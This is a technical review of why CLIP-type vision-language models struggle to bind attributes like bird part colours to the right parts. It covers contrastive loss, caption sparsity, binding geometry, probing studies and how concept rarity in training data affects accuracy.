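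A model can also improve on this test for the wrong reason. Yamada and colleagues added a small network on top of CLIP and trained it to answer questions about photographs. On the natural pairs, the combined model named the right colour 35.2% of the time and the other object's colour 9.4% of the time. But on the unnatural pairs, its accuracy fell to 21.6%, about half that of the original CLIP, and about 70% of its answers were colours that neither object had. They conclude that the training taught it which colours objects usually have, which is the same kind of shortcut that researchers suspect in bird concepts.

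### A bird's main colour

The same difficulty probably explains why CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to all its parts, as Selvaraj and colleagues saw in individual photographs. If CLIP treats an image as a bag of concepts, a bird with a red breast and a black wing will match "a red wing" because the image contains both "red" and "wing". A mostly red bird will score highly for a red breast, a red crown and a red eye.

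The unnaturally coloured fruit is a closer comparison for birds than the natural fruit. A lemon has a typical colour but a wing does not, so the word "wing" gives CLIP little information about colour. If the comparison holds, CLIP should often detect that a bird is orange and black but fail to identify which colour is on the throat. This happened with the orange and black bird for which CLIP ranked both an orange and a black throat among its top phrases. The error rates from the fruit test don't apply to birds, however, because the test used two separate objects on a white background rather than two parts of one bird.

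This bias is a different problem from recognising the species. A score that follows the bird's main colour is based on visible evidence, and it will be right for a bird of one colour even if CLIP has never encountered the species. It fails on birds whose parts differ in colour, for which part-colour concepts are most useful. A simple check would be to score "red wing" only on mostly red birds and see whether the score separates those with red wings from those with black wings. An average over all birds can hide the problem, because most red-winged birds in a collection may also be red elsewhere.

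Separating parts that share an attribute is hard even for a model trained on bird concepts. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the image patch behind a concept score lay closer to the part named in the concept or to another part with the same attribute. With their BagNet-33 model, the patch was closer to the named part 56.9% of the time after training on per-image labels and 51.9% after training on species labels. Chance is about 50%. The model did not use CLIP, so this kind of error can't come only from the way CLIP matches text to images.

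### Deleting the part

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, erased parts from a sample of images by drawing a box around each part and setting every pixel inside it to zero. They compared the concept's score before and after, counting only concepts that GPT-4o had judged to be present. On CUB, the label-free CBM kept 87.2% of its score on average, VLG-CBM kept 90.4%, and their own model, which they trained to use the right region, kept 79.3%.

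These percentages make the models look less sensitive than they are. Jeon and colleagues passed each score through a logistic function, which turns a raw score of zero into 0.5, before they computed the ratio. They also report an average drop of 0.110 for the label-free CBM. If $b$ is the average before deletion, then $b-0.872\,b\approx 0.110$, so $b$ is about 0.86 and the average afterwards is about 0.75. Undoing the logistic function gives raw scores of roughly 1.8 and 1.1, a fall of about 40%. For VLG-CBM, the same calculation gives a fall from about 2.1 to 1.4, or roughly a third. These are estimates because the calculation treats averages as single scores.

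The lowest plausible ratio is also well above zero. In the original label-free CBM, a standardised score of zero means the concept is as strong as in an average training image. If deleting the part lowered the score from 1.8 to zero, the ratio would still be 0.5/0.86, or 58%. The reported 87% therefore means a partial response, though a reader might take it to mean almost none.

Neither figure measures CLIP directly, because both models learn their own concept scores. The test also doesn't control for the effect of adding a black rectangle to the image. A rectangle of the same size placed elsewhere might have lowered the scores by a similar amount. If so, even the partial response would not show that the models use the right part.

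Other studies that did include such controls found little difference. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the named part, the CEM's score fell only 0.003 more than when they blurred an unrelated part. They also cite a study by Raman and colleagues, in which masking changed the concept accuracy of two models on CUB by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether or not the mask covered the relevant part. These models learned from human labels. The CEM's small response is hard to reconcile with its result on the generated birds, where it predicted new attributes far more often than old ones. This may be because blurring a part only removes evidence, while recolouring it adds evidence for another attribute.

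Jeon and colleagues also used heat maps to locate the image regions that affect each concept score. On CUB, the most active area included the named part for 65.3% of the label-free CBM's concepts and 53.8% of VLG-CBM's. For car parts, the figures were 38.3% and 20.9%. VLG-CBM did worse on both, even though its labels come from a detector that draws boxes around concepts. Training a model on labels with a known location evidently does not ensure that it uses that location.

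### Removing the object or the background

In *Dual Risk Minimization*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable evidence for concept phrases. They wanted prompts whose CLIP scores depend on an object and not on its surroundings, so they had GPT-4 describe the visible features of each class without naming it. For example, it described a balance beam as "A long, thin piece of wood or metal elevated off the ground." The researchers compared CLIP's scores for these descriptions with its scores for ordinary prompts such as "an image of balance beam", using 19,097 images from the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet.

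| Prompt | Original image | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 0.347 | 0.239 (−31.1%) | 0.341 (−1.9%) |
| Description | 0.266 | 0.239 (−10.3%) | 0.118 (−55.6%) |

Removing the object hardly changed the class-name score, while removing the background lowered it by almost a third. In one picture of a gymnast's balance beam, removing the foreground raised the class-name score by 7.6%. The description scores showed the opposite pattern, dropping more when the object was removed. Both prompts were scored on the same edited images, so the missing region can't by itself explain why the description scores dropped more than the class-name scores.

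This is good evidence that a description of visible features depends less on the background than a class name does. It is also a better reason than tidiness to remove class names from a concept vocabulary. "Balance beam" probably scores highly on pictures of a gymnasium because people use the phrase to caption the whole scene, whereas few captions would describe a gymnasium as a long, thin piece of wood.

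The percentages need careful interpretation because the cosine doesn't necessarily fall to zero when an object is absent. Li and colleagues note that descriptions of classes that are not in an image seldom get the very low scores one would expect. A score of 0.118 may therefore be close to the score for an unrelated picture, and nearly all of the meaningful part of the descriptions' original score may have disappeared with the object.

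This is consistent with the results for single attributes. Removing the bird would make the score for "yellow crown" fall sharply whether CLIP had used the crown, the species or yellow anywhere on the bird. Li and colleagues' descriptions also combine several attributes, so deleting a balance beam removes its length, material and height above the ground together. A fall of 55.6% can't show whether CLIP's score would change if the beam were still there but made of stone.

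## Why contrastive training leaves fine attributes weak

CLIP's scores change with the colours in a picture, but CLIP often matches those colours to the wrong parts. Researchers have blamed the training loss, the captions, and the use of one vector for the whole image. These causes can act together, but each needs a different fix.

### What the loss rewards

Training only requires CLIP to match each image in a batch to its own caption. Take a batch with the captions "a bird with a red wing", "a car on a bridge" and "a bowl of soup", and suppose the model's vectors record objects but not colours. Each image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with the other two. At a logit scale of 100, the loss for choosing the bird's caption is

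$$
-\log\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{10}+e^{10}}\approx 4\times 10^{-9}
$$

This loss is almost zero, so the batch does almost nothing to make the model encode the wing. If a second bird with the caption "a bird with a brown wing" replaces the car and its caption, a model that does not encode colour gives both bird captions a cosine of 0.30 with the red-winged bird, and the loss rises to $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the model encodes colour well enough to give the right caption a cosine 0.03 higher than the other, the loss falls to 0.05.

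A hard negative is a wrong caption that differs from the right one only in a detail. Random batches probably contain few of them. If one web caption in a thousand described a bird, a batch of 32,768 would include about 33 bird captions. Most of these would differ from the right caption in species, setting or activity, and any one of those differences is enough for the model to identify it.

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how much matching depends on word order. They shuffled the words in captions from two standard test sets, COCO and Flickr30k, and had CLIP and similar models match the captions to images. Most models did only slightly worse, and the same happened when the researchers cut each image into nine patches and shuffled them. They argue that contrastive training uses the same matching task, so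 a model can do well at it without learning which words belong together. But a shuffled caption about a red wing would still contain both "red" and "wing", so the experiment shows that matching seldom depends on connecting the two words, not how often it depends on colour.

Changing the training is a more direct test. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO, with similar images and rearranged captions as hard negatives in each batch. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, compare the result with the original CLIP:

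| The model has to choose | CLIP | CLIP with hard negatives | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| between right and swapped attributes | 63% | 71% | 50% |
| between right and swapped relations | 63% | 81% | 50% |
| the original Flickr30k caption among rearranged ones | 60% | 91% | 20% |

The lack of hard negatives is therefore probably part of the cause, though some of the gain may come from the extra training on COCO's captions. Attributes improved least, and this method can't create a hard negative for wing colour unless the original caption mentions the wing.

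### What the captions leave out

Someone who posts a photograph of a Blue Jay might write "Blue Jay at the feeder", but has little reason to add that its crown is blue. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) call this difference in content between images and captions "information imbalance". They argue that it causes both the modality gap and a bias towards objects over attributes.

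The image encoder has to produce its vector without knowing which details the caption will mention. A simplified calculation shows the effect. Let $\mathbf{o}$ be the direction for "bird" and $\mathbf{w}$ a perpendicular direction for "red wing". A caption that omits the wing has the vector $\mathbf{o}$, and one that mentions it has $(\mathbf{o}+\mathbf{w})/\sqrt2$. If a share $m$ of captions mention the wing, the image vector with the highest average cosine points in the direction of the average caption:

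$$
\mathbf{x}\;\propto\;(1-m)\,\mathbf{o}+m\,\frac{\mathbf{o}+\mathbf{w}}{\sqrt2}
$$

The coefficient of $\mathbf{w}$ in the unit vector is 0.71 when every caption mentions the wing and 0.07 when one in ten does. The calculation leaves out the wrong captions, which affect the real loss, but its result is consistent with Schrodi and colleagues' account that encoders give less weight or fewer dimensions to things captions seldom mention.

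Schrodi and colleagues propose that how well CLIP learns a concept depends on how likely captions are to mention it when it is in the picture. They rule out the simpler explanation, that object words are more common than attribute words, for LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images in which attribute words are more common. A word like "red" can be common across the whole collection even if most captions of red-winged birds leave it out.

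They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and two kinds of distortion. They measured bias as the increase in similarity between two images' vectors when the images share an object, minus the increase when they share an attribute. They trained five models, each with a different property mentioned in every caption, and each model became biased towards that property. In another experiment, they kept the images the same and added more attributes to the captions, which reduced the bias towards the digit and improved accuracy. Because only the captions changed, this is good evidence that captions cause the bias, although the pictures are much simpler than photographs of birds.

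The evidence from real photographs is less specific. Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on CC12M, a set of about 12 million web images, one with full captions, one with half of each caption, and one with a quarter. The modality gap grew as the captions got shorter. Cutting a caption can remove the object's name as easily as its colour, so this doesn't show that attributes suffered most. The models with full and half captions ended with very similar validation losses, although the one with full captions was clearly better at retrieval, so a low loss is weak evidence of how much detail a model has learned.

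A smaller object bias does not guarantee better attribute labels. Across 98 pretrained models, Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between this bias and accuracy on attribute tests. Models that were better at recognising objects were usually better at recognising attributes too. The tests mostly concerned properties of whole objects, such as the material of a shoe, so they are a poor guide to how well models label the attributes of parts, such as the colour of a bird's crown.

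### Connecting colours to parts

Even a caption that mentions the wing may not help if CLIP doesn't link the right colour to it. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers use the term "binding" for linking properties to their objects. A model without binding treats "a red wing and a black head" and "a black wing and a red head" as the same bag of words.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether CLIP matches attributes to the right objects, using 28,748 pairs of captions for real photographs. The correct caption might be "the crouched cat and the open door", and the wrong one "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that small lead may come from the wording rather than the picture, since "open cat" is an odd phrase in any context.

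BLIP, which can also process an image and a text together, scored 88% on this test. Kang and colleagues report only 59.4% for BLIP on the same test, in a comparison of models that embed images and texts in a joint space. They probably compared separate image and text vectors, which would explain most of the difference. That explanation would also fit the fruit experiments of Yamada and colleagues, in which BLIP-2 assigned colours better when it processed the image and text together. SigLIP scored 48.4% in Kang and colleagues' comparison, so its sigmoid loss did not help with binding.

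*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) illustrates the problem with a picture of a red square and a green circle. Given the prompt "a green square", CLIP divides its attention between the two shapes, although neither is a green square. A model that matches colour and shape separately would produce this pattern, though this is only one picture.

Some evidence cited for the bag-of-words account is weaker. In *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) scored captions against a matching image and a similar one with a different subject, verb or object. The two sets of scores overlap heavily, which they take as a sign of bag-of-words behaviour. But scores vary from caption to caption, so the sets can overlap even if CLIP scores the right image higher for most captions. It did so 81% of the time when the verb differed, 87% when the subject differed and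 89% when the object differed. A bag-of-words model could also score the right image higher, because the wrong image lacks something the caption mentions.

### The geometric argument

Kang and colleagues argue that training cannot solve the binding problem in a space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity. They list requirements for representing objects, attributes, spatial relations and negation, and try to prove that a space meeting the requirements for objects cannot meet those for any of the other three.

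For attributes, let $\mathbf{i}(x_a)$ be the vector of an image of object $x$ with attribute $a$, and $\mathbf{t}(a)$ the text vector of the attribute. An image of a car and a ball should score higher with "car" and "ball" than with anything absent. Two cars of different colours should be more alike than a car and a ball. A red car should score higher with "red" than a black car does. Finally, swapping the colours of the car and the ball should change the image vector, so that

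$$
\mathbf{i}(x_a,y_b)\cdot\mathbf{i}(x_b,y_a)<1
$$

From the requirements for objects, Kang and colleagues derive that the best vector for two objects is the sum of their separate vectors, rescaled to length one. They then assume that an attribute adds a multiple of its text vector to the object:

$$
\mathbf{i}(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{i}(x)+p\,\mathbf{t}(a)
$$

Here $\delta$ is small, and $p$ is the same for both objects if the attribute is equally typical of them. With $q$ as the corresponding multiple for attribute $b$, the scene becomes

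$$
\mathbf{i}(x_a,y_b)\;\propto\;(1-\delta)\big(\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\big)+p\,\mathbf{t}(a)+q\,\mathbf{t}(b)
$$

Swapping the attributes gives the same sum, so the vector encodes a car, a ball, red and black, but not which object has which color.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that "red" adds the same direction to every red object. Kang and colleagues call this assumption strong, and their requirements do not imply it. Suppose each object has a direction $\mathbf{e}_x$ and each combination of object and attribute has another, $\mathbf{e}_{xa}$, with all of these perpendicular to each other. Let the vector for the object's name be $\mathbf{e}_x$, and set

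$$
\mathbf{i}(x_a)=\frac{\mathbf{e}_x+\mathbf{e}_{xa}}{\sqrt2},\qquad \mathbf{t}(a)=\frac{\mathbf{e}_{xa}+\mathbf{e}_{ya}}{\sqrt2}
$$

The two scenes are then

$$
\tfrac12(\mathbf{e}_x+\mathbf{e}_y+\mathbf{e}_{xa}+\mathbf{e}_{yb})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12(\mathbf{e}_x+\mathbf{e}_y+\mathbf{e}_{xb}+\mathbf{e}_{ya})
$$

Their cosine is 0.5, so the swap changes the vector. This space also meets the other requirements listed above, and its two-object vectors are still sums of single-object vectors. Kang and colleagues tested whether random noise in the attribute direction would restore binding, and found that the two scenes' vectors stayed nearly identical. But their requirement rules out only exactly identical vectors, and random noise doesn't give each combination a consistent direction.

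The proof therefore applies to spaces in which attributes add up. A space for birds could do better, because 512 dimensions are enough to give each of the 76 part colours in the usual CUB list a direction perpendicular to the others. But a fixed set of directions would not cover new combinations, so an encoder also needs a rule for producing directions for those.

### How real encoders combine objects and attributes

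Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, measured how closely sums of object or concept vectors approximate CLIP's vectors. They used computer-generated scenes of two objects and estimated a vector for each object by averaging CLIP's vectors over all the scenes that contain it. They estimated a vector for each single concept, such as a colour, in the same way. With CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder and separate averages for each position in the scene, sums of object vectors accounted for 84% of the variation in the image vectors, and sums of concept vectors for 71%. For text, the figures were 92% and 84%.

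The assumptions of Kang and colleagues are thus fair approximations for CLIP, but they leave out something important. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from the image vectors, the accuracy of linear classifiers on single concepts fell from 94% to 5%. Their accuracy on whole objects, meaning the right combinations of concepts, fell only from 96% to 85%. Much of the information about how concepts are paired therefore survives without the additive part. Some of it may have little to do with CLIP's training, because classifiers still reached 66% accuracy on whole objects after the same subtraction in an untrained network of the same type.

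Uselis and colleagues also trained pairs of encoders from scratch with a contrastive loss and cosine similarity, then tested them on scenes containing only new combinations. With 125,000 possible objects, the models were worse than chance at choosing the right pairings after training on 30% of the objects, and nearly perfect after training on 40%. With only 400 possible objects, they needed to train on about half. This is strong evidence that a cosine space can represent objects and binding at once.

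A formula that only added concept vectors could not reproduce the pairings in these models. One that also multiplied them element by element, as in $\mathbf{v}_{\text{red}}\odot\mathbf{v}_{\text{car}}$, worked much better. Multiplication gives each combination its own vector, and the same rule works for combinations the model was not trained on. The same formula failed to recover pairings from CLIP's vectors.

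The conditions in these experiments were much easier than CLIP's. Most of the models received scenes as lists of symbols, although Uselis and colleagues found similar results with pixels. The training texts also named objects' properties reliably, unlike web captions. The models' success suggests that better captions and training could substantially improve binding even with single-vector embeddings. The experiments did not cover spatial relations or negation, so they don't address Kang and colleagues' arguments about those.

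The more concepts a single vector combines, the less similar it can be to each one. If it combined $k$ perpendicular concepts equally, its cosine with each would be $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two concepts and 0.19 for 28, the number of questions about each CUB bird. Kang and colleagues found a similar decline in COCO photographs. The more objects a photograph contained, the lower its average similarity to their names, and beyond six to eight objects it was about as low as for images of random noise. Low scores can still rank images correctly, but a small error is then more likely to change the ranking.

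### Missing information or misaligned information

A score for "red wing" can fail because the image vector contains no information about the wing's colour, or because it encodes the colour in a direction poorly aligned with the text vector. If the colour information is missing, rewording the phrase or adjusting its vector cannot help, and researchers need the vectors of individual patches or a different encoder. If the information is present but misaligned, a small correction learned from examples may be enough.

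Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, make the main case that CLIP's image embeddings are missing visual information. They searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics for image pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They call these CLIP-blind pairs. For 150 such pairs, they wrote questions about the visible differences, such as which way a dog is facing. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

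The researchers used GPT-4 to help group the differences into nine types. They then tested whether CLIP-type models could match both images in a pair to the right short descriptions, using 15 pairs for each type. The table shows some of the results for images 224 pixels wide.

| Type of difference | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP SO-14 | DFN ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
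| State and condition | 20.0% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 20.0% | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| Presence of specific features | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Average of all nine types | 19.3% | 37.8% | 39.3% |

A model that chose at random for each image would get both images in a pair right 25% of the time. Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data help only with colour and state. For birds, this suggests that bill shapes and small markings may be harder for CLIP than colours. However, each pair counts for 6.7 percentage points, so many of the differences in the table amount to one or two pairs.

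These results don't prove that the information is missing. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, which leaves room for a consistent difference in one attribute. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) reports that CLIP's image vectors work well for classification when researchers compare them along the directions that matter for the dataset. The matching test also uses text vectors, so a model could fail it because its image and text vectors are misaligned. Tong and colleagues chose pairs on which CLIP and DINOv2 disagree, so their figures don't measure how often CLIP misses a detail in ordinary photographs.

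Their experiment with LLaVA, a language model that receives CLIP's patch vectors through a trained adapter, is better evidence of a weakness in the image encoder. Replacing part of CLIP's features with DINOv2's improved LLaVA's answers about visual details, though it made the model worse at following instructions. Since LLaVA doesn't compare images with CLIP's text vectors, poor alignment with those vectors can't explain the improvement. CLIP's features either lacked some of the detail or held it in a form that LLaVA's adapter couldn't use.

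Koishigarina and colleagues argue for the misalignment explanation. They trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict an attribute of one object in a two-object scene, using only CLIP's image vector or only its text vector. The scenes came from two computer-generated datasets, CLEVR, which shows coloured shapes, and PUG:SPARE, which shows animals. They tested the probes on pairings of attribute and object absent from the training scenes.

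| Test | CLEVR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image vector | 96% | 95% |
| Probe on the text vector | 100% | 100% |
| Cosine score, right caption against swapped caption | 58% | 50% |
| The same after a learned linear map on the text vector | 95% | 94% |

With eight possible attributes, a random guess is right 12% of the time. A fairer baseline is about 50%, because a probe that detected both colours in the scene but not which object had which could guess between the two. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on those encoders' image vectors reached 66%. Probes on CLIP's image vectors reached 96%, well above that, so the vectors do contain information about which attribute belongs to which object.

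The last row of the table contradicts Kang and colleagues' claim that reprojecting CLIP's vectors cannot fix binding. The reprojection in that row is a single matrix that aligns the text vectors with information already in the image vectors, and it leaves both encoders unchanged.

Another experiment, closer to finding a small part in a busy picture, tested detection of a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, where neither colour nor shape alone is enough to identify it. Probes on CLIP's image vectors were right over 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's image-caption similarity scores stayed at chance. But crowding made at least some information harder to recover. When probes had to name the colours of particular objects, their accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes.

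Realigning the text vectors also helped much less on real photographs. A map trained on COCO captions raised accuracy on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' attribute test only from 63% to 69%. Retraining both encoders with hard negatives gave 71%, so the fixed vectors were not the only obstacle. The training captions may have been too sparse or too messy for either method, or the vectors may contain less binding information for real scenes than for simple generated ones.

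Uselis and colleagues offer a reason why CLIP's two encoders don't align on their own. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its objects, then tested them on new combinations. Once training covered more than 30% of the objects, the predicted vectors contained the right concepts with over 80% accuracy, but for CLIP's image encoder they gave the right combinations at most 20% of the time. They infer that each encoder learns something close to a separate code for every combination, so the image and text codes need not agree on new ones. This explanation is incomplete, because Koishigarina and colleagues' probes did work on new pairings. CLIP's vectors must follow some rule that a linear classifier can use, even if the small networks could not reproduce it.

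In the text encoder, too, similarity between vectors can fail to show a link that the encoder has represented. *TIE* (2026), which presents a method for making image generators follow their prompts more closely, analyzes how CLIP encodes phrases with several objects. It reports that first-layer attention indicates which attribute belongs to which object, but that similarities between the final token vectors do not indicate this clearly.

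The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of detail. Koishigarina and colleagues used a few large, distinct objects, while many CLIP-blind pairs differ in direction, viewpoint or a small feature. The colour of a whole bird may be easy to recover from CLIP's image vector even if the shape of its bill is not.

Selvaraj and colleagues got a large gain on CUB by adding a layer trained on a few labelled photographs per species, which is the best hint of misalignment for bird parts. But the layer may have learned to recognise species and recall their usual markings, which requires no information about the part visible in the photograph.

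The edited bird images of Bader and colleagues would allow a stricter test. A researcher could train a probe for "yellow crown" on CLIP's image vectors for some species and test it on others, using birds with yellow on another part as negative examples. If the probe worked where the text score failed, the problem would be in the text vector. If the probe also failed, no method that only adjusts the text vector could detect crown colour, though a more flexible classifier might.

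## Rare concepts and rare attributes

CLIP can also get a concept wrong because its training data contained few examples of it. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet is 60% to 80%, but below 10% for more than ten classes, such as the night snake. To find out whether rarity is the cause, researchers have to count how often each concept occurs in hundreds of millions of unlabelled images.

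### Counting a concept

A concept's frequency is easiest to measure in the captions. For *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly class names and nouns from the test captions. They indexed the nouns in every training caption and counted the captions that contain each concept. For a name of several words, they looked up each word separately and kept the captions that contain all of them.

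They also counted concepts in the images instead, using RAM++, a model that tags pictures from a given list of concepts, along with GPT-4's description of each concept. They accepted only tags with a probability of at least 0.7, which avoids false tags but misses some true ones. Their main results use a third count, the number of image-caption pairs in which both searches find the concept.

The two searches found no concept in common between the image and the caption in 5.3% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36.5% of those in YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr photographs. When the researchers checked 200 pairs from each set by hand, they judged 7% and 40.5% to be mismatched, respectively. The problem is probably worse for attributes, because a pair counts as a match even if the caption names the bird but none of its markings.

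Counting the captions that contain a concept's name gives too low a number if the concept has synonyms, since a search for "sneaker" misses "running shoes". The count can also be too high if the name has several meanings, as a search for "tiger" also finds captions about tiger sharks and Tiger Woods. Parashar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for other names for each concept, searched the captions for all of them, and had the language model Llama 2 discard captions that used the word in another sense. They refined the definitions they gave Llama 2 until over 85% of the captions it kept in a small sample used the word in the intended sense. They could not measure how many captions the search had missed.

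Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, counted concepts using dictionary synonyms and a hand-made list of exclusions, such as ignoring "truck" when counting rams. Their counts agree well with those of Parashar and colleagues on most datasets, but not on DTD, a texture dataset. Textures are the closest thing to attributes in these studies, so counts of attributes are likely to be the least reliable. Bird vocabularies have the same difficulty, because "crown", "bill" and "buff" have common meanings unrelated to birds.

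### Ten times fewer examples

Udandarao and colleagues compared their counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of the CLIP type and 24 image generators, across five training sets of 3 million to 400 million pairs. Average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count $f$:

$$
\text{acc}(f)\approx a+b\log_{10}f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{acc}(f/10)\approx\text{acc}(f)-b
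$$

If one concept has a tenth as many examples as another, its accuracy is therefore $b$ points lower, however common the other concept is. The table gives the average accuracy (in %) of ViT-B/16 models on 17 classification datasets, by the number of matching pairs for each concept.

| Training set | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
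| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

With LAION-400M, accuracy rises by 18.6 points over three tenfold increases in the number of examples, so $b$, the gain per tenfold increase, is about 6 points. If CLIP recognises a concept with 5,000 examples 70% of the time, it should recognise one with 500 examples about 64% of the time and one with 50 about 58%. Raising the second concept from 64% to 70% would take 4,500 more examples. Udandarao and colleagues call the data requirement exponential because each equal gain in accuracy takes about ten times as many examples. These estimates are approximate, since the three measured gains are 5, 4 and 9 points.

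Accuracy depends on more than a concept's count. Concepts with one to ten matching pairs reach 12% accuracy when the model trains on CC-3M and 52% when it trains on LAION-400M. The larger set has no more counted examples of these concepts, so the model must be learning about them from related images or from examples that the search missed. Missed examples would also explain why concepts with a count of zero do as well on LAION-400M as those with a count of one to ten.

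Rare concepts may also be harder to recognize for reasons other than their rarity. The rarest ones in the study include many birds and aircraft, and an Airbus A310 is difficult to tell from an A300 no matter how many examples a model has seen. Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend after removing the 50 million training images most similar to one of the test sets, but this does not separate rarity from difficulty. The trend in models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs is better evidence that rarity itself matters, because that set has a different mix of concepts. If difficulty alone produced the trend, changing which concepts are common should have weakened it.

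### Averages and individual classes

Wen and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Across 41 open CLIP models, they found only a weak correlation between a model's accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and how often that class appeared in the training captions. The correlation was weaker than for ordinary classifiers, and it shrank as the training sets grew.

They attribute part of this to how CLIP is trained. An ordinary classifier chooses among all 1,000 classes at every training step and learns to favour the frequent ones. In their experiments, a CLIP batch of 1,024 pairs contained only about 600 of the classes, so a rare class was compared with fewer of the frequent ones. When they gave an ordinary classifier a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards frequent classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions. More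 descriptive captions reduced CLIP's bias further.

Wen and colleagues also give examples of rare classes that CLIP recognises well. By their count, 29 ImageNet classes appear fewer than ten times in YFCC-15M, and a CLIP model trained on that set reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them. Accuracy on the 29 classes ranges from 0% to 100% and averages about 48%, which is higher than the 32% to 38% that Udandarao and colleagues list for YFCC-15M models on ImageNet as a whole. Rarity is unlikely to improve accuracy, so some of these classes are probably easy to recognise or more common than the count suggests. For example, Wen and colleagues found only one caption that mentions "potter's wheel", which is hard to believe for a set of 15 million Flickr photographs. They accept that their search may have missed cases.

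The two studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. Udandarao and colleagues averaged the accuracy of many concepts with similar counts, and averaging hides how much individual concepts vary. Suppose accuracy rises by 6 points for each tenfold increase in frequency, the logarithms of the counts have a standard deviation of 1, and individual classes scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure). The correlation across classes is then

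$$
\frac{6}{\sqrt{6^2+25^2}}\approx 0.23
$$

Averaging 100 classes at each frequency reduces the scatter to 2.5 points and raises the correlation to 0.92. The same data can therefore show a weak correlation across individual classes and a strong one across averages. Wen and colleagues see this when they group their classes by frequency. The rare groups still do worse on average, but classes within each group vary widely.

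The choice of concepts probably matters as well. Udandarao and colleagues mixed 17 datasets, some with easy, common classes and others with rare, similar ones, which would make the slope steeper. Wen and colleagues' main result covers only ImageNet. When choosing concepts, it is better to test one with a low count than to drop it on that basis alone.

### Rare words, rare sights and rare pairings

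A concept can be rare because people seldom use its name, although they often photograph the thing itself. ImageNet has a class called "cash machine", for example, but "ATM" is ten times as common in LAION's captions. Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym and left the images and the encoder as they were, so any change in accuracy comes from the words. These are their results for an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M:

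| Dataset | Original names | Most frequent synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 68.0% | 76.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 51.5% | 57.5% |
| DTD (textures) | 54.5% | 59.9% |
| Cars | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet | 62.9% | 63.6% |
| CUB | 63.8% | 64.0% |

Over nine datasets, the rarest fifth of the classes gained 4.4 points and the others gained 2.1. This narrowed the gap between the two groups from 13.2 points to 10.9, so rare wording explains only a small part of the gap. Some synonyms also do harm, such as ChatGPT's suggestion of "big cat" for "tiger", because "big cat" is easy to confuse with ImageNet's "tabby cat". Parashar and colleagues therefore dropped any synonym whose text vector was closer to another class name than to its own.

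The gain on CUB is tiny, probably because most of its species have only one common English name. The Bank Swallow, also called the sand martin, is an exception. None of these experiments replaced the name of a bird's attribute, but the gain on textures suggests that "reddish-brown" is worth trying in place of "rufous", or "back of the neck" in place of "nape".

Using a synonym doesn't help if the thing itself is rare in the training images, as is probably true of the night snake. The most relevant evidence is Udandarao and colleagues' count of matching pairs, because it requires the concept to appear in both the image and the caption. The count still can't fully distinguish rare things from rare names. For example, "sand martin" is another name for the bank swallow, but an image of the bird captioned "sand martin" would not count towards "Bank Swallow".

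Two common things can also be rare together, such as a Blue Jay and a yellow crown. Udandarao and colleagues counted each concept in isolation and leave combinations to future work. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, took these up with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

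$$
\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}
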